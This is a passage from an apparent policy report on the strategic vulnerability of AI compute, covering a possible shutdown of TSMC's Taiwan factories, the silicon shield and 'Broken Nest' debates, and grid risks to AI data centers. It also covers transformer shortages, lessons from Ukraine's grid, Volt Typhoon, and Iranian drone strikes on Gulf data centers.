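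How long a chip factory in Taiwan would take to resume production depends on why it stopped. A wafer spends roughly three months going through hundreds of steps, so a sudden halt can ruin much of the work in progress. If the machines were intact and the staff still there, production might resume within months. If a war destroyed the EUV machines, TSMC would have to wait for replacements from ASML, which builds only a few dozen a year for all its customers. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could halt production without damaging the factories. The outage would then last about as long as the blockade plus the time needed to restart.

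### What Arizona and Japan can make

TSMC expects its Arizona output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, with about the same proportion of working chips as in Taiwan, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona* reports that the plant already makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors and chips for AMD and Apple. Work on the site's first advanced packaging facility was due to begin only this year. Until that facility opens, or Amkor or another contractor can package the processors in America, those made in Arizona will depend on packaging plants in Asia.

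Factories in Japan cannot yet replace Taiwan's. TSMC's first factory there makes 22- and 28-nanometer chips, which are several generations too old for AI accelerators. The company has upgraded its plans for the second factory, which is now intended to make 3-nanometer chips.

American politicians have set much higher goals than TSMC's plans support. Trump administration officials have demanded that 40 percent of chip manufacturing move to the United States by 2028, according to the Stimson Center, and Trump has said America could capture half of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy ministry expects the United States to have about 15 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and 20 percent in 2036. These percentages measure different things, but the ministry's fit better with what TSMC is building, since 13 of the nearly 20 plants it has in development are in Taiwan.

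### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than the AI boom. The journalist Craig Addison set it out in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), and then in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. Taiwan was the third-largest maker of computer hardware, and companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on its factories. Addison argued that an attack would interrupt their supplies and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares in the United States, Japan and Europe. Washington had never promised to defend Taiwan, but he thought losses on that scale made it highly probable that it would. He compared this to the Gulf War, in which he believed the American-led coalition cared more about Kuwait's oil than about Kuwait. He reasoned that Chinese leaders could foresee this and would think hard before attacking.

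Addison's argument changed with the industry. By 2009, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to the Chinese mainland, he later recalled on SemiWiki. An attack on Taiwan would therefore also disrupt factories in China. The Taipei Times (2009) summarized the newer argument as a claim that attacking Taiwan would be self-destructive, and quoted Intel's Andy Grove calling it "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction."

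In the 2001 version, the shield depends on how badly the United States needs Taiwan's chips, because China is afraid of American forces. The 2009 version bases it instead on China's own need for the chips, because China is afraid of wrecking its own economy. In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, appealed to China's own losses, saying an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil in both countries, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

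War on the Rocks adds the condition that TSMC must depend on foreign inputs to make its best chips, which Addison's versions leave out. China can't expect to gain by seizing the factories and running them, because they would soon need foreign machines and materials that China could no longer buy. If TSMC could make those chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China could gain from seizing the factories.

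### Objections to the shield

The most common objection is that China wants Taiwan for political reasons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks points out that China's claim predates semiconductors and would be just as strong if Taiwan were a poor farming society. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) similarly argues that Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it thought it was about to lose the chance of unification. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), Jared McKinney, a professor at the US Air War College, replies that this confuses wanting Taiwan with deciding to invade. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded because the harm would have outweighed the benefits, and that chips are one source of that harm.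 He is right that chips can matter without being decisive, but then the shield is one deterrent among several and could fail in the crisis Defense Priorities describes.

Valuable factories could also attract an attacker. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry. NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃* reports that Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, says the company dislikes the word "shield" because a shield is usually hit first. Young also doubts that any country would send troops just for chips. Defense Priorities thinks the United States shouldn't, since a war between great powers would do far more harm than losing the chip supply. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns of the same danger to the United States.

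Export controls also weaken the shield. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. McKinney argues that losing access to Taiwan's output in peacetime leaves China with less to lose in a war. If China can replace the missing chips, it has less reason to fear a shutdown, but if it can't, seizing Taiwan's industry may look like its only way to catch up. He therefore thinks the controls make it more important to convince China that it could never use the factories it captured.

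### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) believed China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so deterrence by denial was failing. They proposed that Taiwan and the United States instead deter China by threatening punishment that would not require a war between great powers. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole under a broken nest.

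The central threat in McKinney and Harris's plan was to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded Taiwan. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so losing the factories would halt its technology industry during a war and harm it for years afterward. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. Sanctions and the prospect of Taiwanese resistance would add to the deterrent. They cited Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. They also wanted the United States to assure China that it did not support formal independence for Taiwan, so that China would find it tolerable to leave the island alone.

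The article became the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. It proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories, but some American politicians adopted a blunter version in which the United States would make the threat. Congressman Seth Moulton said in 2023 that the United States should tell China it would "blow up TSMC." Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, wrote that it would be "insane" to let China capture the company intact.

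Taiwan's government rejected both. When Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that American officials were considering evacuating engineers and destroying plants, defense minister Chiu Kuo-cheng told the legislature, "There is no such plot," as Chung reported. Chen Ming-tong saw no need for one, because TSMC could not operate without ASML and other suppliers and so would produce nothing for China, according to Gizmodo. After Moulton's remark, Chiu said Taiwan's forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raised the practical problem that Taiwan would need chips to keep building missiles during the war.

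American critics objected to the idea of destroying the factories. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told Moulton that losing TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. Sacks agreed with Chen that withholding American tools and support would disable the factories without explosives. He also thought the talk of destruction helped Chinese propagandists and could make Taiwanese people less willing to fight. Hioe, writing from Taiwan, made a similar complaint about Moulton and Colby.

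McKinney replies to Flournoy that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway. He replies to Sacks and Chen that Chinese engineers learned to make better chips with older lithography machines than outsiders expected, and might eventually get captured factories running. He welcomes disabling the factories' machines remotely as a milder substitute for demolition. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan. However, the command might not get through during a war.

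All of these threats are hard to believe, because once an invasion had begun, carrying them out would not stop it and would destroy Taiwan's own livelihood. An automatic mechanism would solve that problem but could be triggered by accident. A further difficulty by 2026 was that the United States had more AI capacity at stake in those factories than China did.

### What a shutdown would cost each side's AI

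Without TSMC, the United States would lose many times more new compute than China would, at 2026 production rates. Under Epoch AI's production forecasts, the United States would gain about 16.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if it received 72 percent of Nvidia's output, the share it has received since 2022. Huawei should add about 880,000, mostly for use in China.

Huawei does not need TSMC's current output, since SMIC can make its processors. The Taiwanese financier 黃 writes in the column *地緣政治重塑半導體新格局* that Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the leading seller in China and has found ways to compensate for less advanced chips. But Washington has largely excluded Nvidia from that market, so Huawei's lead is a modest achievement. SMIC has no EUV machines, so a smaller share of its chips work and each working chip costs more. Its revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes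 this to orders for consumer electronics, memory and the lesser chips that surround AI processors, so the increase is weak evidence of growth in accelerator production.

China also still depends on Taiwan for AI. TSMC manufactured most of the processors in the smuggled chips that make up perhaps a third of China's compute. If 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output reached China, legally or otherwise, it would roughly equal Huawei's entire output. A shutdown of Taiwan's factories would end those imports. War would probably also interrupt the supply of foreign memory, and Huawei's output could fall by about three-quarters if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. SMIC would lack spare parts for its foreign machines. China could therefore lose most of its new compute too, though the amount would be far smaller than the American loss.

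Outside AI, China may well be the more exposed country, because millions of Chinese jobs depend on making cars, phones and other goods that contain chips. A Chinese leader might see some advantage in a shutdown if only the AI race mattered, but would see much less after considering the threat to employment.

### How long existing compute would last

A shutdown of TSMC's factories would stop its supply of new chips, but every model now running could keep running. An attack on data centers would destroy chips already in use. The rough estimate below puts the American stock at the end of 2025 at 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China's at two million, then adds 2026 production. It assumes that American purchases would grow 2.5-fold in 2027 without a shutdown, in line with the recent trend in sales, and that Huawei's output stays at its 2026 level.

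| Date and scenario | United States (million H100-equivalents) | China (million H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 31 | 2.9 | 11 to 1 |
| End of 2027, factories working | 73 | 3.8 | 19 to 1 |
| End of 2027, factories stopped all year | 31 | 3.8 | 8 to 1 |

The estimate leaves out Google's chips, production in Arizona and all new Chinese imports, so the ratios are probably too high. The difference between the last two rows is more reliable than either row alone. A one-year shutdown would leave the United States with about 43 percent of the compute it would otherwise have, but still far ahead of China.

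The lead would also last. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 32 years to close the gap as it stands at the end of 2026. If it doubled its output every year, it would need a little over four years, and longer once Arizona's output is counted.

Wear would slowly reduce both stocks. If between 5 and 10 percent of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 to 77 percent would still work after five years. Companies could keep serving today's models for most of a decade by retiring the least efficient machines and using their parts to repair others. They would find it much harder to train models that needed several times more compute than the last generation, and developers in both countries have relied on such increases. China's smaller stock would shrink at about the same rate, and Huawei could keep replacing some of the failed chips.

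Losing Taiwan's factories would make a loss of installed chips much slower to repair. With the factories working, Nvidia could replace half of the American chip stock, as it stood at the end of 2025, in nearly four months. If those factories had stopped and Arizona could supply a tenth of Nvidia's current volume, replacing the same number of chips would take more than three years.

China could slow American AI by disrupting Taiwan's chip factories, without needing a weapon that can reach the American mainland. Losing the largest American campus would set the national total back by about three weeks, while a year without new chips would set it back by a year. If China had a preventive motive, acting against Taiwan would therefore be more effective than attacking a campus in Texas. But China could hardly do so without starting the war over Taiwan that it has avoided so far, and it would damage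 an industry it hopes to govern.

### Moving production to the United States

Every factory that TSMC opens in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose in a shutdown of Taiwan's factories, and therefore what China could gain by causing one. RealClearPolicy argued in 2022 that, for this reason, moving research and leading-edge production to America would strengthen deterrence. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a Taipei trade show in September 2026 that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability," according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

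Many Taiwanese fear the opposite effect, that the United States may be less willing to fight for Taiwan if it needs the island less. *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism* (Sacks, 2025) describes unease about what moving supply chains would mean for Taiwan's security. 黃 complains that Taiwan once guarded its technology closely but now lets its most advanced processes leave, and that the government can no longer influence TSMC's decisions. Young supports overseas factories as insurance, but imagines that if China invaded, the United States might destroy the plants in Taiwan and rely on those in Arizona. Broken Nest would then do less harm to the United States, which would make an American threat to carry it out more believable to China and more alarming to Taiwan.

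Taiwan's government says the island will remain indispensable. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in July that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Tung stresses that each new process starts in Taiwan and that the main research centers are staying there. David Feith, a former White House official, also calls Taiwan's role irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but he worries that the island spends too little on its defense (Fan, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026). Industry leaders sound more resigned. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and Tien Wu, chief operating officer of ASE, said of such moves, "I don't think we have a choice" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles*, 2026).

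The effect of relocation on the shield depends on which of Addison's arguments one accepts. Production in Arizona reduces American dependence on Taiwan, which weakens the 2001 argument that the United States would come to Taiwan's rescue. It does not supply China, so the 2009 argument that China would wreck its own economy still holds, except where export controls have already cut China off. Relocation and export controls together therefore weaken both versions of the shield, though slowly, since Taiwan would still have about 85 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030.

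Relocating chip production slowly and visibly could also give China a reason to act early, much as unfinished defenses at a data center might. A shutdown in Taiwan would harm American AI more in 2027 than after Arizona has several more factories. But China also has a reason to wait, because its own chipmakers are improving and a later shutdown would harm it less. Waiting favors China if its production grows faster than Arizona's. But if Huawei stays short of memory while the American factories open on schedule, China's opportunity to slow the United States through a shutdown will shrink before China can do without Taiwan's chips.

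## The electricity supply of AI data centers

A power failure would stop all installed AI chips at once, whereas a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories would leave them running. Even undamaged chips could sit idle for hours or years, depending on what had failed. An attacker who could not reach a data center, or did not want to bomb one openly, might therefore attack its power supply instead.

### From the power plant to the chip

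Transformers at the power plant raise the voltage of the electricity so that transmission lines can carry it a long way with little loss. Transformers at a substation near the campus lower the voltage again. Cables and smaller transformers then distribute the electricity among the buildings, and power supplies in or near the cabinets turn it into the low-voltage direct current that chips need.

The electricity that powers the chips also drives the pumps and chillers that cool them. Without cooling, a cabinet that draws more than 100 kilowatts would overheat within minutes, so the operator would have to switch off even chips that still had power. Training is easy to interrupt because when one building loses power, the synchronized chips in the others may have to stop too. Saved copies of the model protect most of the finished work, but the developer can't recover the computing time lost during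 the outage.

Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus need 1,037 megawatts as of early November 2026. With the 20 percent it assumes for overheads at Amazon's sites, the campus needs about 1,240 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus should need more than twice that in 2028, and Epoch AI expects four other American campuses to pass 1,500 megawatts for their computers alone by then. Huawei's Horinger campus is much smaller, though Epoch AI projects that the power its computers need will roughly double to 351 megawatts by early 2028.

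### The limits of batteries and generators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for American and Canadian grids. NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) describes how data centers respond to disturbances in grid power. Batteries supply power immediately, until either the disturbance ends or diesel generators start. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start.

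Batteries that could run a whole campus for longer would be very expensive. *Energy System Resilience* (2026), a study of Ukraine's wartime grid by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes batteries that cost €125 million and can supply 200 megawatts for two hours. New Carlisle would need about 75 times as much stored energy to run for one day, which would cost more than €9 billion at the same price.

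Diesel generators can run as long as they have fuel. If each supplied 2.5 megawatts, a campus the size of New Carlisle would need about 500 of them. At a typical rate of consumption, they would burn about eight million liters of diesel a day, or well over 200 tanker loads. Data centers commonly store enough for a day or two. In a widespread blackout, they would then have to compete for deliveries with hospitals, water utilities and telephone networks. When Ukraine ran short of diesel in early 2022, the generators for these services were at risk.

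An operator might reasonably provide backup power for its cooling, its networks and the machines that serve users, but not for every chip it uses for training. A long outage would then disrupt training more than service to users, just as losing a large site would.

### The Virginia disconnections

On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and the local voltage dipped several times within a minute and a half. The grid's protective equipment worked properly each time, but the dips triggered the data centers' own controls to switch to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. NERC found that about 1,260 megawatts of that demand did not return for hours.

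The computers apparently kept running on backup power, but the grid suddenly had more electricity than its customers were using. Frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels, and operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC noted that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. Power Magazine points out that a data center's own records show no problem in such an event, which helps explain why the industry was slow to treat these events as a problem.

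A larger disconnection followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reported that about 3,800 megawatts of data-center demand disconnected from the grid after a mechanical failure on one line. This was nearly 4 percent of the demand PJM was serving at the time. The first disconnections raised the voltage, which led other data centers to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write binding reliability standards for data centers, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

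Dozens of separate buildings reacted together to the same fault. This matters for measuring exposure because two campuses 20 kilometers apart, although dispersed against a missile, may count as one site when the grid fails.

### Replacing transformers

A utility can often repair a fallen line in days, but a replacement for a large transformer can take years to arrive. These transformers may weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The firm's survey in Power Magazine found that by the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that power plants use. In May 2026, pv magazine USA cited analysts at the consultancy PwC who said the wait for high-capacity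 units had reached as much as four years.

Rising demand causes much of the delay. American demand for power-plant transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers by 116 percent, partly because of data centers. Wood Mackenzie expected supply to fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. The shortage is worst for the largest units. EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that the small transformers used in local distribution took about 30 weeks to deliver in mid-2025, down from more than 100 in 2023.

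If a campus with 5 percent of American compute stood idle for 128 weeks because it had no transformer, the loss would equal about 1.5 months of the country's total computing. That is slightly more than the loss if an attacker destroyed the campus and the owner rebuilt it in two years. But this is close to a worst case, because large campuses usually have several transformers and could run partly on the ones that survived. American utilities keep and share some spares, and the government could move an urgent order to the front of the queue. In 2024 an advisory council to the president recommended a national reserve of transformers, with the government as the buyer of last resort.

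### What the attacks on Ukraine's grid show

Russia's campaign against Ukraine is the best evidence of how a modern grid stands up to sustained attack. Russia had struck the grid 5,796 times by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that it could turn on when needed, the IEA reported in 2025. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* puts the capacity in service before the winter of 2025–26 at 17.6 gigawatts, after losses to occupation and bombing. Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter* estimates that further strikes cut this to between 10.5 and 12 gigawatts, against a peak demand of about 18. The energy minister put available capacity at under 10.

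Ukraine's grid still functions, though many people have gone without power for days at a time. Crews have often repaired damage almost as fast as it accumulated, and by the following spring the shortage had shrunk to about one gigawatt when no attack was under way. Russia has therefore had to keep attacking to sustain the shortage. For the winter of 2026–27, forecasters quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* expected a maximum shortage of 2.57 gigawatts if the attacks did not get worse, and more than twice that if they did.

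In Ukraine, the electricity supply was sometimes limited by delivery rather than generation. Russia turned to the country's 3,500 substations in the winter of 2025–26 because Ukraine defended its power plants better, according to Hindustan Times' *Ukraine’s power grid is struggling under Russia’s blitz*. In November 2026, President Zelensky said the country was producing more electricity than it used but could not deliver enough of it to Kyiv and several other regions, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. Ukraine's three working nuclear plants supply more than half its electricity, and an enemy could not bomb them without risking a radiation disaster. Damage to substations has forced even these plants to reduce their output.

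Spare equipment made a large difference to repairs. In January 2026, the Embassy of Ukraine's *Request for help from the embassy* said that energy companies had no power transformers left in stock. Many donated transformers did not match Ukraine's equipment and needed extra engineering work, but two from Lithuania went straight into service because both countries had inherited the same voltages from the Soviet grid. The IEA concludes that countries should standardize their transformers and store spares before a crisis.

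Doing the same to the American mainland would take a larger campaign than China could mount there with conventional weapons. Russia fired about 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones at Ukraine's energy system in 2025, most of them over a short distance. American forces could reach more of China's grid, but that grid is many times larger than Ukraine's. Ukraine's experience is a better guide to what happens near a front line, or in a small country within range of a hostile neighbor.

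An AI campus can lose power even if nothing near it has been hit, because attacks elsewhere on the grid can force a government to choose who gets the remaining electricity. One campus the size of New Carlisle would use about 7 percent of Ukraine's winter peak. A government that was rationing power to apartment blocks would find it hard to justify supplying such a campus, unless it considered the AI essential to the war. For lesser emergencies, a 2025 Texas law already allows the grid operator to cut off large new data centers before it blacks out homes.

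### American and Chinese power systems

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has more spare capacity. According to official statistics in each country, China's generating capacity at the end of 2024 was about 2.3 times its peak demand, compared with about 1.7 times in the United States. Much of this capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available when demand peaks. The difference between the countries is much smaller without wind and solar, with China's capacity exceeding its peak demand by about a third and America's by about a quarter.

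China needs some of that advantage because its AI chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.84 for Colossus 2. But even if all of China's compute were as inefficient as Horinger, it would need only about four gigawatts, well under 1 percent of the country's average electricity output. Electricity is very unlikely to limit how quickly China could restart its AI data centers after an attack, unless the attack also damaged the lines and substations that supply them.

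China has also built more transmission than the United States. Its ultra-high-voltage lines carry power from the west and north to the coastal cities, and its westward data-center program puts computing close to where much of that power originates. The United States has three main grids with only weak links between them, so a failure in Texas can hardly spread to Virginia. Grid Strategies, an American consultancy, counted just 55 miles of new high-capacity line completed in the country in 2023. China's long lines let one region supply another during a shortage, but each carries so much power that losing one causes a larger disruption. China has also had local shortages despite its national surplus. In 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan so severely that the province closed factories.

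The difference in transformer manufacturing matters most for replacement time. Imports supply about 80 percent of American power transformers, according to DistroForge, a trade blog. China makes more than half the world's transformers by most estimates and exports many of them. In a war, China would still have its own factories unless American forces attacked them, while the United States would depend on friendly suppliers and on shipping. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) shows manufacturers expanding in the United States, Mexico and South Korea. Mexican factories can deliver by land, but South Korean ones would be close to any war over Taiwan.

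In the earlier comparison, the United States recovered faster than China from a large attack because it could buy chips faster. An attack that destroyed transformers and spared the chips would reverse this. American owners would have working chips but no power to run them for a long time, while China could probably restore supply sooner.

### Chinese access to American networks

Distance protects the American grid much less against hackers. In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several allied agencies reported in a joint advisory that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including some in Guam. They said the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

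The agencies thought ordinary spying could not explain this choice of targets. They assessed with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks to the systems that control physical equipment, so that it could disrupt them in a major crisis or war. China denies any involvement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Americans at a private meeting understood Chinese officials to have hinted at responsibility and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

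The advisory does not mention AI projects, and it does not show that China could black out a large region or keep its power off. The best-known precedent suggests a cyberattack on its own may have only a brief effect. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, utilities restored it within about six hours, largely by operating equipment by hand. An outage that short would barely delay an AI project, but it could still help an attacker at the start of a war if the victim's forces were relying on AI at that moment. Volt Typhoon's access therefore suits wartime or preemptive use better than preventive use, unless China could also damage equipment that takes years to replace.

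### On-site generation

Several American developers have put gas turbines beside their campuses, mainly because a grid connection would have taken years. A campus that produces its own power keeps running when the regional grid fails, and it does not take electricity from households in a shortage.

Suppose ten equal campuses share a grid that has a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. If each campus instead had its own plant with the same chance of failing, the expected loss would still be 10 percent of their combined compute. But the chance of losing all ten campuses together would fall from one in ten to one in ten billion, provided the plants fail independently.

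Failures at different power plants can be linked, because many plants may draw gas from the same pipelines. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas disabled gas wells and power plants. The resulting power cuts shut down equipment needed to deliver gas to other plants. Stored fuel would help, but a gigawatt campus uses so much that it would not last long.

On-site generation puts the chips and their power supply in one place, so one attack may disable both. Damaging the power plant alone may be enough to shut down the data center. Ukraine found small, scattered generators harder to target and easier to restore than large plants. Putting many small turbines on one campus provides only part of that benefit, because they stand close together and share a fuel supply. Large gas turbines, like large transformers, have waiting lists of several years.

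A campus with both its own power plant and a grid connection is less likely to lose power than a campus with only one of them. If each source could supply the whole campus and had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. The company would have to pay for capacity it rarely used, and it has little commercial reason to buy more backup than its customers demand. A state worried about sabotage or cyberattack might find the extra capacity worth subsidizing. It would help much less against missiles, which could still hit the chips themselves.

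### When an attack on power becomes an attack on civilians

Building data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, does little to protect civilians if an attacker strikes a grid that they share with a city. CNN reported that in February 2026, Kyiv residents had power for only one and a half to two hours a day in severe frost (Lister and Gak 2026, *‘We must get through the next few days’*). The UN human rights office found that Russian attacks that winter left hundreds of thousands of people without heat or hot water for weeks. A state that attacked a shared grid only to interrupt a training run could cause the same kind of harm, whether or not the law on civilian infrastructure allows the attack.

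The victim would probably respond to the harm it suffered, not to the attacker's stated aim. In the earlier example, the attacker gained about 34 units and lost 20 by striking country A's data centers. If it instead caused the same delay by blacking out A's cities, and lost 60 to A's retaliation, the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Civilian dependence on the grid may therefore deter attacks, much as a threat of punishment does, but it also makes any attack that does occur more dangerous. Giving a campus its own power plant would limit the harm from a strike, but it would also remove that restraint and could make a strike easier to order, because the attacker could disable the campus without turning off anybody's heating.

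Restraint has been hard to restore once it breaks down. In early 2026 Russia and Ukraine briefly stopped attacking each other's energy systems at American urging. Within six days of the pause lapsing, Russia had launched two massive drone and missile attacks on the Ukrainian grid. In October President Trump announced another energy ceasefire. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*, Zelensky counted 76 Russian attacks on energy sites over the next week, and Ukraine, which said it had at first held back, resumed its own strikes. The blackouts do not appear to have broken Ukrainians' will to fight, so neither side has gained much from the escalation.

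If the United States or China attacked the other's grid, the target would also find the attack hard to interpret. An attacker could use the same access to a utility's network to delay an AI project, slow troop movements or frighten the public. American officials who discovered China using such access would have to guess its purpose, and might assume the worst. American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, so Chinese planners could not be sure that the United States would treat even a brief outage as minor sabotage.

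An accident could cause the same alarm as an attack. On July 22, 2026, a fault caused data centers drawing 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power without warning. The grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion, presented their preliminary findings 15 days later. Engineers must have known much sooner that a part had broken, but leaders in a confrontation over Taiwan might not wait even a few hours for them to rule out sabotage.

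## American AI data centers in the Gulf states

Most American compute is far from any enemy that could hit it with conventional weapons. Since 2025, however, American companies have planned some of their largest data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, within range of Iran's drones and missiles. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged smaller data centers that Amazon already ran in the region. Iran has little AI computing, so it had almost nothing to lose from retaliation in kind.

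### Why American companies build there

Gulf governments can pay for data centers that few private investors would fund alone. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion. He writes that in many of the deals the Gulf state supplies the capital, so the American company risks much less of its own money.

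These governments can also supply electricity quickly. Developers in the United States may wait years for a grid connection, whereas state-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), this coordination is harder for competitors to copy than the country's abundant energy. The UAE has no large electricity surplus, and its biggest planned campus would raise national consumption by a quarter, so it is building new supply. This includes a solar and battery project that should deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027 and a one-gigawatt gas-fired plant for data centers.

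Land is plentiful too. The original plan for the campus, near Abu Dhabi, covers 26 square kilometers, more than seven times the area of the Stargate site in Abilene. Soliman adds that the Gulf is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. The shorter delay matters for some services, but it makes little difference when an AI model takes several seconds to write an answer.

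Data centers in the Gulf also need American chips, which companies can export there only with Washington's permission. In May 2025, President Trump dropped the Biden administration's planned limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import. He toured the Gulf the same month and promised chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Saudi Arabia won final approval in November 2025 to import tens of thousands of advanced chips, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Phenomenal World (2026) calls the new arrangements a striking reversal, since Gulf money had flowed into American technology for two decades and American technology companies are now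 putting some of their essential infrastructure in the Gulf.

### The planned campuses

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, which would eventually draw up to 5 gigawatts, about four times as much as Colossus 2 does now. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

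The UAE's AI minister said in January that the project would cost more than $30 billion, about 50 percent above the previous spring's forecast. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies this figure to all 5 gigawatts. Reuters applies it only to the first phase, which fits Soliman's price per gigawatt much better.

The first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi are due in 2026. In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity by the end of the year. It also said the war had not delayed the work because much of the equipment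 was already stored at the site, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, however, The National wrote that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that the later phases were still only plans.

Humain, a state-backed AI company, is the main builder in Saudi Arabia. It aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and plans to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. xAI has also announced a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom, which was still under construction in April 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Soliman counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned capacity across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but this total includes national targets as well as announced projects.

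### The strikes of March and April 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS confirmed both hits and warned that recovery would be slow, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

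The drones badly impaired two of AWS's three "availability zones" in the UAE. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Cloud companies build several zones so that a fire or flood in one will not stop the others, but this offers less protection against an enemy, who can choose to hit two at once.

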